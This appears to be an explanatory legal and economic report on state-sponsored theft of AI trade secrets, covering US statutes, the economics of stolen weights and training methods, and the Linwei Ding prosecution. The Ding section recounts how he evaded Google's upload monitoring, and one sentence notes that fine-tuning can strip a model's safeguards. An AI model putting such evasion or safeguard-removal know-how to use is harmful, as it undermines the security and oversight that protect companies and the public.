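# State-sponsored theft of AI trade secrets: where enforcement fails and what is proposed

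## AI trade secrets and the United States laws that protect them

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The formula for Coca-Cola is the usual example. The secrets of artificial intelligence (AI) companies include chip designs, training methods and trained models. A foreign state or a company it backs can save years of work by stealing them. Most of the American cases concern China. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 created two federal crimes that cover such theft: economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign government, and theft of trade secrets, which does not. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has also let owners sue in federal court.

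### What counts as a trade secret

The crimes and the civil claim share the same definition of a trade secret, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. It covers almost any business, scientific or technical information, in any form, if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because people who could profit from it neither know it nor can readily find it out by proper means. Theft, bribery, deception, breach of a duty of secrecy and electronic espionage are improper means. Reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by studying it) and arriving at the same idea independently are lawful.

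Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, easily pass the value test, since anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it. Whether they are secret depends on the company. Developers keep the weights of most commercial models secret and release them when they market a model as open, according to *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the intellectual property blog Written Description. Even then, the data and methods behind the model usually stay secret. Nobody fully understands the weights, including the engineers who produced them. In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (2025), Villasenor, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, told a House subcommittee that a similar lack of understanding should not matter for algorithms that change as an AI system learns. The same reasoning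 applies to weights, because the definition of a trade secret depends on what outsiders do not know and does not require the owner to understand the secret.

A training recipe is the set of choices a laboratory makes to turn data into a model, such as the order of the data, the settings of the training run and the fixes for runs that go wrong. In *Protecting Our Edge*, testimony for a software industry association, Mohr (2025) listed training methods among the strongest candidates for protection. Mohr also included failed experiments, because a rival who knows which approaches fail does not have to try them.

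Employees can also take part of a training recipe by memorising it, and this is no defence. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, memorised facts can be trade secrets if they meet the definition. According to Villasenor, an engineer may not take an employer's algorithms to a competitor but may use general knowledge and experience to write new ones there. With a training recipe, it will often be hard to separate trade secrets from general knowledge and experience.

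A dataset can qualify as a trade secret even if every page in it came from the public web, because the secret is how the firm selected, cleaned and labelled the data. A chip design qualifies as long as the documents stay inside the firm, although buyers can lawfully take apart a chip sold on the open market. Google had some protection against that because it rented out time on its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, through its cloud service. The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, describes this rental service.

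The same indictment indicates what prosecutors regard as reasonable measures. Google had guards, badge readers and two-factor logins. It logged transfers out of its network, limited sensitive files to staff whose work required them, and made every employee sign a confidentiality agreement. The Department of Justice alleged that Ding nevertheless uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. Measures can be legally reasonable even if they fail to prevent a theft. Reasonable protection is harder to establish for a model that the public can query. Courts give weight to passwords and restrictive terms of use, but Written Description warns that information a user can extract with simple prompts is arguably not reasonably protected.

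### Why AI firms prefer secrecy to patents

A patent is stronger than a trade secret in one respect, because it binds even a competitor who makes the same invention independently. But a patent requires the invention to be published, which can happen within 18 months. This makes patents a poor fit for training methods, because rivals could read the published method and use it privately, and the owner would have little chance of detecting the infringement.

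Many AI inventions cannot be patented. Ghiam and Pauling (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets*, trace part of the difficulty to the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Alice v. CLS Bank*, after which many software inventions counted as abstract ideas, which are not patentable. Models built from off-the-shelf algorithms may lack novelty, and an invention made mainly by a machine may not qualify because it lacks a human inventor. Trade secret protection requires no application, has no fixed term, and covers datasets and other material that patents do not. Its weakness is that nearly all of these assets are digital files, which anyone who gets past the security can copy quickly.

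### The two crimes

Title 18 of the federal code makes economic espionage a crime under section 1831 and theft of trade secrets a crime under section 1832. Both sections, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage*, cover the same acts: stealing a trade secret or obtaining it by deception; copying, uploading or sending it without authorisation; and receiving, buying or possessing it while knowing it was stolen. Both also cover attempts, and conspiracies once any member takes a step to carry them out. The offences differ in their penalties and in what prosecutors must prove about the purpose of the act.

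| | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent or knowledge | Intent |
| Harm to the owner | Not an element | The accused must intend it or know that it will follow |
| Link to commerce | Not an element | The secret must relate to a product or service in, or meant for, interstate or foreign commerce |
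| Maximum for a person, per offence | 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine | 10 years in prison and a fine under the general federal rules |
| Maximum for an organisation, per offence | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

A foreign instrumentality is any body, including a company, that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, manages or dominates. A foreign agent is an official, employee or representative of a foreign government.

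Congress added the multiple of three to § 1831 in 2013 and to § 1832 in 2016; before that, an organisation faced only the flat sums. "Value" means the value to the organisation that took the secret, including the research costs it avoided. If a stolen training recipe spared a company $200 million of experiments, the ceiling would be at least $600 million. A $10 million fine would be trivial for a large AI developer, so the penalty is significant only because of the multiple, and only if a court can convict the company and collect the fine.

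### When theft becomes espionage

An engineer at a Californian AI company who copies its training recipe to a personal account commits theft of trade secrets if she intends to use it at a rival firm in Texas and knows that this will harm her employer. The same is true if the rival is a private start-up in Shanghai, because taking a secret to a foreign company does not by itself make the theft economic espionage.

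Suppose that before copying the file, the engineer had agreed to build a computing cluster for a laboratory that a Chinese ministry runs. Because the laboratory is a foreign instrumentality and she knows it will gain from the recipe, the copying is economic espionage. The charge doesn't require that an official asked her for the recipe or that she delivered it. District Judge Vince Chhabria settled both points in the Ding prosecution in April 2025, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). Chhabria also read "benefit" broadly enough to include a strategic or reputational gain to the government. But the gain has to go to the government itself. A benefit to China as a country is not enough, nor is the engineer's hope of getting rich from an opportunity that Chinese policy created.

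A start-up that hopes to sell its services to public universities and city governments falls between these cases. Judge Chhabria held that such an allegation was enough to bring Ding to trial. But in August 2026 he set aside the jury's espionage verdicts for lack of evidence, while leaving the theft convictions in place, as The Standard reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*.

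Timing can also defeat a prosecution under § 1831, as Adams and Brown (2026) point out in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*. If the engineer copies the recipe in May with only a private job in mind, and first approaches the ministry in November, the approach is weak evidence of what she intended in May. Prosecutors may still have a case, because § 1831 separately prohibits sending a secret. If she emailed the recipe to the ministry in November, she would commit a new offence with a new intent. If she only offered her services, prosecutors would have to argue from her continued possession of the file, which § 1831 also lists as a prohibited act.

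### Four degrees of state involvement

"State-sponsored theft" is a loose phrase, and people use it for at least four situations that look quite different in court.

In the clearest cases, a state directs the theft. In 2014, American prosecutors indicted five officers of Unit 61398, a hacking unit of the Chinese army, over intrusions at companies including Westinghouse and Alcoa. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, recounts the case. If prosecutors can show that army officers did the hacking while on duty, they have most of what they need to show whom it was meant to benefit.

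In other cases, the state rewards whoever holds the secret but plays no part until it has arrived. In *Protecting Our Edge*, Jensen gave Congress an example from the chip industry. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, won more than $800 million after suing Xtal, a Silicon Valley start-up, over stolen software. China's government gave a related Chinese firm, DJEL, the official status of "little giant", which it reserves for promising smaller companies. Such a reward may encourage later thefts, but it is evidence of a thief's intent only if the thief sought it from the start. Xiaorong You, a chemist who took coating formulas from Coca-Cola and another employer, had planned with a Chinese partner to win money from a talent programme, a government scheme that pays experts abroad to bring their knowledge to China. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021.

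The legal question is simpler when a state-owned firm receives the stolen secrets. If a foreign government substantially owns or controls the firm, the firm is itself a foreign instrumentality, so prosecutors need only show that the thief meant it to benefit or knew that it would. Getting such a firm into court is harder. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes how the Pangang companies, which belong to the Chinese state, spent years disputing whether prosecutors had validly served them with a summons.

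When the recipient is a private foreign firm, § 1832 applies without difficulty, but § 1831 applies only if there is proof of some further benefit to the foreign government. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria saw no indication at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties. ITIF regards the boundary between private and state as thin in China, where a 2017 law obliges all organisations to assist intelligence work and Communist Party cells take part in company decisions. This is a persuasive reason for American firms to be careful, but it is too broad to prove an element of a crime. If the 2017 duty were enough, every Chinese company would be an instrumentality and the words "substantially owned, controlled" would have no effect.

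### Suing, and reaching conduct abroad

A company whose trade secret has been misappropriated can sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act without waiting for prosecutors. It can sue anyone who acquired the secret knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, and it can also sue over unauthorised use or disclosure. "Reason to know" is easier to prove than knowledge, and a civil plaintiff need only show that its account is more likely true than not.

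The court can order the defendant to stop. It can also award the owner compensation for its losses plus any further gain the defendant made, or a reasonable royalty instead. If the taking was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to three times the damages in total, plus legal fees. The owner has three years to sue from the day it discovered the theft or should have. A judge may not bar someone from a new job merely because of what that person knows. The owner must describe the secret in enough detail for the defendant to answer, which Villasenor expects to be awkward for a company that cannot explain how its own algorithm works.

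Many recipients of stolen secrets are abroad, and American courts presume that criminal statutes do not apply there. The Department of Justice's *Extraterritoriality*, an archived page of its manual for prosecutors, explains that Congress wrote § 1837 to overcome that presumption. The law applies to conduct abroad if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States, such as an engineer copying files in California.

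A much smaller act in the United States can also satisfy this requirement. Employees of Motorola Solutions, the American radio maker, took its secrets in Malaysia to Hytera, a Chinese competitor, which used the resulting products at a trade show in the United States. A federal appeals court held that this one act allowed Motorola to seek damages for all of Hytera's foreign sales involving the secrets, according to Mintz's *Trade Secret Thieves Beware* (2024). Clifner's *Hyter-ritoriality* (2026) argues that the court misread the statute by treating "offense" and "misappropriation" as the same thing. The paper would limit "offense" to the improper acquisition of the secret, and it is hard to see how a trade show could further an acquisition that was already complete. For now, the broad reading helps American plaintiffs a good deal, at least against defendants with assets that a court can seize.

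### How the secrets get out

Trade secret law applies well to insiders such as Ding and You, who had authorised access but broke a duty of secrecy to their employers. It also applies to people who break into a company's network, since its definition of improper means includes electronic espionage. Google announced in 2010 that it had lost source code in this way, to an operation that ITIF traces to Chinese academic institutions. The attackers got in after a Google employee clicked a link in a message, though Reuters reported at the time that Google was also investigating whether staff in its China office had helped them. The difficulty with hackers is identifying and arresting them.

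In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers to give it some of the other's abilities. Any customer of a public AI service can collect those answers, without an insider or a break-in. Jensen told Congress that intellectual property law was not designed for this. The developer reproduces what the model can do without taking its code, and may have violated only the terms of use. The developer can also argue that studying a product's answers is reverse engineering, which the statute permits.

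## What a foreign developer gains from stolen AI secrets

The value of a stolen AI secret to a foreign developer depends on what the developer already has. Anyone with enough computing power can use model weights immediately. Using a training method also requires skilled engineers, and using a chip design requires a kind of factory that few countries have.

In most American cases the recipient is Chinese, and Chinese developers are not far behind American ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models lagged the best American models by an average of about seven months from 2023 to the start of 2026. Mahmood (2026) gave a House committee this estimate in *China’s Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*. Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded.

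### Model weights

Mahmood told the committee that a thief can run a stolen model immediately or fine-tune it, training it a little further for a new purpose. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards, so that it will help with a cyberattack. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. The security chief of Anthropic, an American AI developer, said in 2023 that he spent almost half his time thinking about how to protect the file containing the company's model weights.

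Running a stolen model still takes chips. A few servers would be enough for a team of hackers or weapons designers, but a service with millions of users needs data centres. A company that sold access to the model would also risk the owner recognising it. Stolen weights therefore probably suit an army or an intelligence agency better than a business.

Stolen weights lose their value quickly, because better models appear every few months. They also reveal little about how to build the next model. They show the stolen model's size and internal layout, but not its training data, the settings of the training run or the experiments that failed. The thief can use the stolen model to write helpful training examples for a new one, but still has to know how to train it.

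### Training methods

Developers find good training methods by trial and error, and at many leading laboratories these experiments use most of the computing power. A rival who has the results can skip much of that work. A foreign recruiter still has good reason to want the engineer as well as the files, because the files rarely contain everything a rival needs. Engineers learn from experience how to spot a training run that is going wrong, and settings that work on one company's chips may fail on another's.

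Suppose a Chinese developer is seven months behind and steals a method that cuts the computing power needed for training to a third. A training run that would have cost $300 million would then cost about $100 million, or the developer could spend the same $300 million and get a model that would otherwise have cost about $900 million.

How many months this saves depends on how fast the leaders are moving. If bigger clusters and better methods together multiply their effective computing power by ten each year, a threefold saving is worth 12 × log 3 ÷ log 10, or about 5.7 months, and the lag shrinks from 7 months to 1.3. In this example, the first model trained with the method is also assumed to appear after four months, and the developer is assumed to have been able to use the method within 18 months anyway, through a published paper or a new recruit.

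| Months since the theft | Lag after stealing weights | Lag after stealing the method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 months | 7 months |
| 4 | 4 months | 1.3 months |
| 7 | 7 months | 1.3 months |
| 12 | 7 months | 1.3 months |
| 18 | 7 months | 7 months |

The stolen weights remove the thief's lag behind the leaders on the first day, but the leaders keep improving and the theft does not advance the thief's own research. After seven months, the thief's own models are as good as the stolen one, so the weights no longer give an advantage. The stolen method reduces the computing power that every training run needs for more than a year. If the leaders' effective computing power grew only fivefold a year, the method would be worth about eight months of progress, which is more than the whole lag. The method also appeals to Chinese developers because American export controls restrict their supply of chips,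 and a threefold saving in computing power is equivalent to having a cluster three times the size.

The comparison changes if the stolen model is good at AI research. The thief could then use it to help design its successor, and would keep part of the gain after the seven months ended.

### Chips, data centres and data

Engineers design a chip for a particular manufacturing process. Export controls keep China from buying the machines that make the most advanced chips, so a Chinese firm with a stolen American design would usually have to rework it for an older process and accept a slower chip. Leading designers release a new generation every year or two, and the rework could easily take that long. The firm would gain more from individual ideas in the design than from the whole design.

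Data-centre designs are easier to use. They cover how to make thousands of chips work as one machine and how to keep a training run going when some chips fail. The files Linwei Ding took from Google included material of this kind. A developer with plenty of ordinary chips could learn from it, and the knowledge probably stays useful longer than any one model. Software written for Google's own chips would still need to be rewritten to run on other chips.

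A cleaned and labelled dataset takes the least skill to use, because the recipient can train on it without knowing how the owner made it. Most of its contents go out of date slowly. The expensive part is the material that paid experts wrote or graded, since anyone can collect web pages. However, a full training set can be far larger than the model's weights, so a thief may prefer to copy the instructions for filtering it.

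### Evidence from East Germany

The best evidence on whether espionage narrows a technology gap comes from the Cold War. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had informants in Western companies, and its database of what they sent back survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used this database to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry. Their working paper of the same title (2017) describes the data and method at length.

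The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants, with a date and keywords for each. Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign items to 16 industries. About two-thirds of the items they could place concerned computers and electronics. For each industry, they measured the gap between West and East Germany in total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They then tested whether the gap narrowed more over the next three years in industries about which the Stasi had received more material, relative to the industry's output. They controlled for patenting in both countries, the initial size of the gap and lasting differences between industries.

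The gap narrowed more in those industries. In the published version, an increase of one standard deviation in stolen material narrowed it by 7.3 percentage points, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022). Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East German productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. The working paper puts East German productivity in 1989 at about 35% of West Germany's, so without the spying it would have been about 30%. The working paper's estimate of the effect was less than half the published one. The direction of the result looks solid, but its size seems to depend a good deal on the model's design.

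Glitz and Meyersson tested whether the Stasi had sent its informants into industries that were about to catch up anyway. They predicted the flow of material from informants who were already in place in 1970, before any later change in the Stasi's priorities, and also looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting. Both methods gave larger effects than the main estimate. The stolen material had no clear link to the productivity of 18 other countries relative to West Germany, as one would expect if only East Germany received it.

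Much of the material was probably useless. Stasi evaluators rated only 2.8% of the assessed items very valuable, and these items produced most of the gain. The gain was largest in industries that were already close to the West German level, presumably because their engineers could use what they received.

In electronics, the Stasi's main target, East Germany fell further behind West Germany despite its spying. West German productivity was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989, though the working paper estimates that it would have reached 6.6 times without the stolen material. Stolen technology could also be slow to arrive. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann, of the East German firm Carl Zeiss Jena, asked for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered only part of what he requested, between May and September 1988.

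Spying also displaced domestic research. Industries that received more stolen material later applied for fewer patents. The historian Kristie Macrakis had judged the Stasi's programme a failure, partly for this reason. Glitz and Meyersson confirm the damage to research but consider the programme a success because the gain in productivity was greater. They estimate that the programme added about €4.6 billion to output in 1988. The whole foreign intelligence service had an operating budget of some tens of millions of marks, though they advise caution about the budget figures. Other countries did worse, including the Soviet Union, whose stolen technology often led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017).

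China's AI developers resemble the East German industries that gained most, because they are close behind the leaders and have engineers who can use what they get. They also face export controls, as East Germany did. If a few stolen items produce most of the benefit, a single training recipe could be worth more than thousands of routine files.

But East Germany had few lawful ways to learn from the West. A Chinese developer can read published research, download open models and hire people who have worked in California, so a stolen secret is more likely to duplicate something the developer could have learned lawfully. The study found no harm to West German productivity, but East and West German firms hardly competed for the same customers. American and Chinese AI companies do, so theft may do more harm to its victims.

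### The loss figures quoted in Congress

Members of Congress usually describe the scale of the problem in dollars. At a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 22 April 2026, Senator Thom Tillis said Chinese theft of intellectual property costs $400 billion to $600 billion a year, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026). The committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, gave the same range without a source in a written statement, published in the committee's *Grassley Sounds the Alarm on Chinese Theft of American Intellectual Property* (2026). Medill, the news service of Northwestern University's journalism school, covered the same hearing but gave the range as $225 billion to $600 billion and credited it to the FBI. Two years earlier, Evanina (2024), a former head of American counterintelligence, gave Congress an estimate of $300 billion to $600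 billion and attributed all of it to the Chinese Communist Party.

The $600 billion figure appears to come from the IP Commission (2017), a private group chaired by a former director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China. The commission added up three kinds of loss. The table's upper figure for counterfeits comes from a news report by Wiseman (2017).

| Kind of loss | Low estimate | High estimate | How the commission reached it |
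|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit and pirated goods | $29 billion | $41 billion | It assumed that at least 20% of the fakes replaced a genuine sale |
| Pirated software | $18 billion | $18 billion | 0.1% of US GDP |
| Stolen trade secrets | $180 billion | $540 billion | 1% to 3% of US GDP |
| Total | $227 billion | $599 billion | |

These totals cover theft by every country. The commission called China the main culprit and noted that 87% of the counterfeit goods seized at the American border came from China and Hong Kong. But customs officers mostly seize goods such as clothes, watches and shoes, so that figure is not evidence of who steals trade secrets.

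Trade secrets make up 79% of the low total and 90% of the high one. These figures rest on an estimate that trade secret theft costs 1–3% of GDP, from a study by the consultancy PwC and CREATe, a non-profit group that helps companies protect their secrets. CREATe's head, Passman (2014), told the Senate in *Testimony of Pamela Passman* that the study used other illicit activity, such as fraud, corruption and black markets, as a stand-in for trade secret theft. *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, objects that the study did not build its estimate from actual cases. It quotes the economist Stephen Roach, who called the step from the stand-in data to 1–3% of GDP "a rather large leap of faith".

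The estimate is also old, since it applies those percentages to an $18 trillion economy. Grassley's statement puts American GDP in 2024 at $29 trillion, so the same method would now give $290 billion to $870 billion for trade secrets alone. The $400 billion at the bottom of the senators' range may come from Evanina's 2015 estimate of the cost of hacking, which he gave while in office. All these estimates predate the boom in large AI models, so they are no guide to the theft of AI secrets.

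Mark Cohen, the first American intellectual property attaché in Beijing, advised the commission and then resigned. In *Practical Proposals to Address Intellectual Property Misappropriation from China*, Cohen (2026) told the April hearing that he had thought the data overstated and that many of the complaints did not involve intellectual property. His China IPR blog post *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019) examined an earlier figure of $250 billion, which may go back to a 1993 magazine article. He had once used that figure himself to argue that the size of the problem justified a higher diplomatic rank for the attaché.

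Cohen contrasts these totals with more careful official work. In 2010 the US International Trade Commission estimated the annual loss from infringement in China at $48.2 billion (range $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion). The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied counterfeiting the same year and decided it could not produce a figure. The popular totals leave out technology that foreign companies must hand over to do business in China, and Cohen suspects a huge shortfall in royalties, so he does not conclude that the true loss is small.

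Even a more accurate estimate of the owner's losses would not measure what the thief gains. A stolen training method could save a rival a year of experiments, but the owner might lose nothing until the rival's products began to take customers.

### Whether theft explains China's progress

In his statement, Grassley attributes China's economic and military gains to stolen patents and trade secrets. Mahmood makes a similar argument about AI. Chinese models have stayed a few months behind American ones, and Mahmood argues that independent research would be very unlikely to produce such a regular gap, while copying the answers of American models would. This is weak evidence, because a firm that read the leaders' papers, hired their former staff and studied their products would also trail them at a fairly steady distance. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much such copying speeds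 up Chinese AI.

China also does much research of its own. Cohen told the Senate that China has the world's largest patent office and increasingly licenses technology to other countries, including the United States. Its drug companies were among the first to do so. He acknowledged that many Chinese patents of the past decade were low quality and that state planning had often led to waste. Mahmood notes that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degree in China. He treats this as a security risk, but it is also evidence that Chinese universities produce people who can do AI research without stolen secrets.

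Beijing denies the accusation. Medill reported that on the day of the Senate hearing, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "entirely groundless" and said China was strengthening its protection of intellectual property. Such a sweeping denial is hard to reconcile with cases such as that of Xiaorong You, whose Chinese partner company received state grants for a business that was to use the stolen coatings. But those cases prove particular thefts, and they don't show that theft accounts for most of China's progress.

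### Nortel and Huawei

The collapse of Nortel, a Canadian maker of telecoms equipment, shows how hard it is to prove what a theft caused. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that hackers had access to Nortel's network from at least 2000, using the passwords of seven senior managers, including the chief executive. They copied research reports and business plans. Brian Shields, who led the company's internal investigation, traced the intrusion to China and believed it had helped Chinese competitors. Nortel went bankrupt in 2009, while Huawei, a Chinese rival, became one of the largest companies in the industry. Huawei has denied any involvement.

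In 2004, according to ITIF, a Huawei employee entered a trade show in the middle of the night, took the cover off a competitor's networking device and photographed the circuits. His badge listed his employer as "Weihua". The incident does not connect Huawei to the Nortel files, and Nortel had other troubles. It lost most of its market value in the telecoms crash that began in 2000, and an accounting scandal followed. University of Ottawa researchers who interviewed former executives mainly blamed Nortel's culture and weak finances for its failure. Huawei also spent heavily on research and lawfully hired some of Nortel's engineers after the bankruptcy.

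To show that the hacking made Huawei successful, an investigator would have to prove that the files reached Huawei, that its engineers used them, and that the company could not have done as well with its own research and the people it hired. The public evidence does not prove that Huawei even received the files. Stolen model weights would be easier to trace, because a copy contains the same numbers as the original, or nearly the same after light fine-tuning. A stolen training method may leave nothing in the finished model that the method's owner could recognise.

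## Linwei Ding and Google: a theft proved, espionage not proved

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. From May 2022 to the spring of 2023, he copied more than 1,200 internal documents to a personal account while he looked for opportunities in China. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The judge later set aside the espionage verdicts, mainly because the evidence that Ding wanted to work with the Chinese state dated from months after the theft.

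### From one start-up to another

Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since August 2020. According to an account of the trial in The Wire China, a business magazine, the recruiter introduced him to six companies from 2021 to early 2022, with little success. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, thought he had too little experience with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI. Another company worried that his experience was too specific to Google.

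In April 2022 the recruiter put Ding in touch with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi, a data-security start-up. Ant Group, a private payments company, had recently invested in it. Ding and Yuan spoke by video in May, and on 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to his personal Google account. In June Yuan offered him the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, and Ding accepted. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents.

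That August, Yuan asked him to brief Rongshu's engineers on Google's internal document library. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential after they left the job. American law makes a similar distinction between an employer's secrets and an engineer's general experience. Ding's answer makes it hard to believe he thought the documents were his to keep.

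Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and the two men changed their plans. By February they wanted to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. Yuan named the project Zhisuan, or "smart computing". In April they pitched it to three venture capital firms, none of which invested, and at the end of the month Ding resigned from Rongshu. His uploads stopped on 2 May 2023, according to the Department of Justice.

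Ding kept the name Zhisuan and went on without Yuan. On 30 May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains start-up founders and invests in their companies. Prosecutors said his application included a video in which he presented Google's technology as his own, and that he set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president to act as his referee. When MiraclePlus asked to speak to the vice-president, Ding downloaded a program for disguising his voice. MiraclePlus accepted him and later took a 7% stake in his company, which he incorporated in October.

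Ding began dealing with state bodies that autumn. In November, he discussed a 10-million-yuan investment with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and met officials of a government technology zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also signed a cooperation agreement with an institute at a public university in Sichuan. On 24 November, Ding told investors in Beijing that he would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform, and his slides listed Sugon, a state-owned maker of supercomputers, as a prospective customer. Around the start of December, he applied to a Shanghai district's talent programme, promising to help China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

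### How Google found out

Google's monitoring software missed the uploads for 19 months. Ding copied text and screenshots into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those. A member of Google's security team testified that the copying removed details the software relied on, such as a document's author and original folder. The software was also tracking about six million uploads and downloads a day.

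While in China in early December 2023, Ding uploaded another 66 files, and this time Google noticed. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and the company's security staff suspected that he planned to poach them. An investigator questioned Ding by video on 8 December, and closed the case after he said he had no other job and signed an affidavit that he had deleted all of Google's confidential material.

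Meanwhile, an intern swiped Ding's badge at the California office at his request, so that he would appear to be there. The indictment describes an alert Google designed for cases where an employee's badge and computer are in different places, but the company did not detect this one.

Google then learned of Ding's talk in Beijing around 29 December from someone outside the company, whose identity is not public. It searched his network history and found the earlier uploads. Ding, who had resigned three days before, went to the office the next morning and deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop before Google locked it remotely. Google referred the case to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his home the next day. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January.

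Google's logs provided much of the evidence once investigators knew whom to look for. But Ding might well have left the country with the files if he had not advertised his connection to Google on a public stage.

### What he took

The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three cover Google's own AI chips, the Tensor Processing Units: the internal specifications of the chip, the design of the machines and larger systems built around it, and the software that manages them. Two cover the machines Google designed to hold GPUs and the software that makes thousands of GPUs work together. The last two cover the SmartNIC, a card that moves data quickly between machines, and its software. None covers model weights or training data.

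Reports of how much Ding took vary because some count everything he uploaded and others count only the trade secrets. He uploaded 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages in all, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. Prosecutors said that 105 of those documents contained trade secrets, and The Wire China puts these at 2,425 pages. These are the "more than two thousand pages" in the Justice Department's statement on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. By the prosecution's account, then, about one in six of the pages he uploaded contained trade secrets.

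### The charges and the verdict

The March 2024 indictment charged Ding only with theft, in four counts, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The superseding indictment of February 2025 raised the theft counts to seven, one for each category of secret, and added seven matching counts of economic espionage. Every count covered the period from June 2022 to 17 April 2023.

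The trial lasted 11 days. Ding's lawyers argued that he had copied the documents as personal notes to help him remember his work, and that he was doing what many Silicon Valley engineers do before they start a company. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. These points were a weak defence against the theft charges, which do not require that the thief succeed.

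To prove espionage, prosecutors relied on Ding's presentations to investors, which cited Chinese government policy on AI, and on his application to the talent programme. They also argued that he meant to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, welcomed the verdict in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

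At a hearing in April 2025, well before the trial, District Judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the charges go to a jury, and in June 2026 he rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

### Why the judge set aside the espionage verdicts

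Chhabria upheld the theft counts in an order of 29 June 2026. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes him citing "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" when he uploaded the files, which was all those counts required.

The espionage counts depended on whether Ding had the Chinese state in mind when he committed the offence, so Chhabria had to decide when the offence took place. At two hearings, in May and June, he told prosecutors that Ding had completed the theft by April 2023. Ding's dealings with state bodies came the following autumn, and Chhabria thought it "too great a leap" to infer Ding's intent in the spring from his actions in November.

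Prosecutors could point to one act after Ding began courting state customers. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files from his personal account to his own computer. If that download was itself a theft of trade secrets, the jury could have judged his intent at that time.

In May, prosecutor Roland Chang told Judge Chhabria that the uploads and the download were separate instances of the same crime. Chhabria replied that he did not see how moving files Ding had already stolen "to a different medium" could be theft. The statute gives Chang's argument some support because it lists downloading as a prohibited act. In June, Chang's colleague Molly Priedeman described the uploads and the download as parts of a single continuing course of conduct.

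According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, Chhabria said that prosecutors had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said they could have fixed this "with a few sentences" at trial. Knowing possession is also an offence, so a prosecutor might have argued that Ding committed espionage by possessing the stolen secrets in the autumn, but the period charged in every count of the indictment ended on 17 April.

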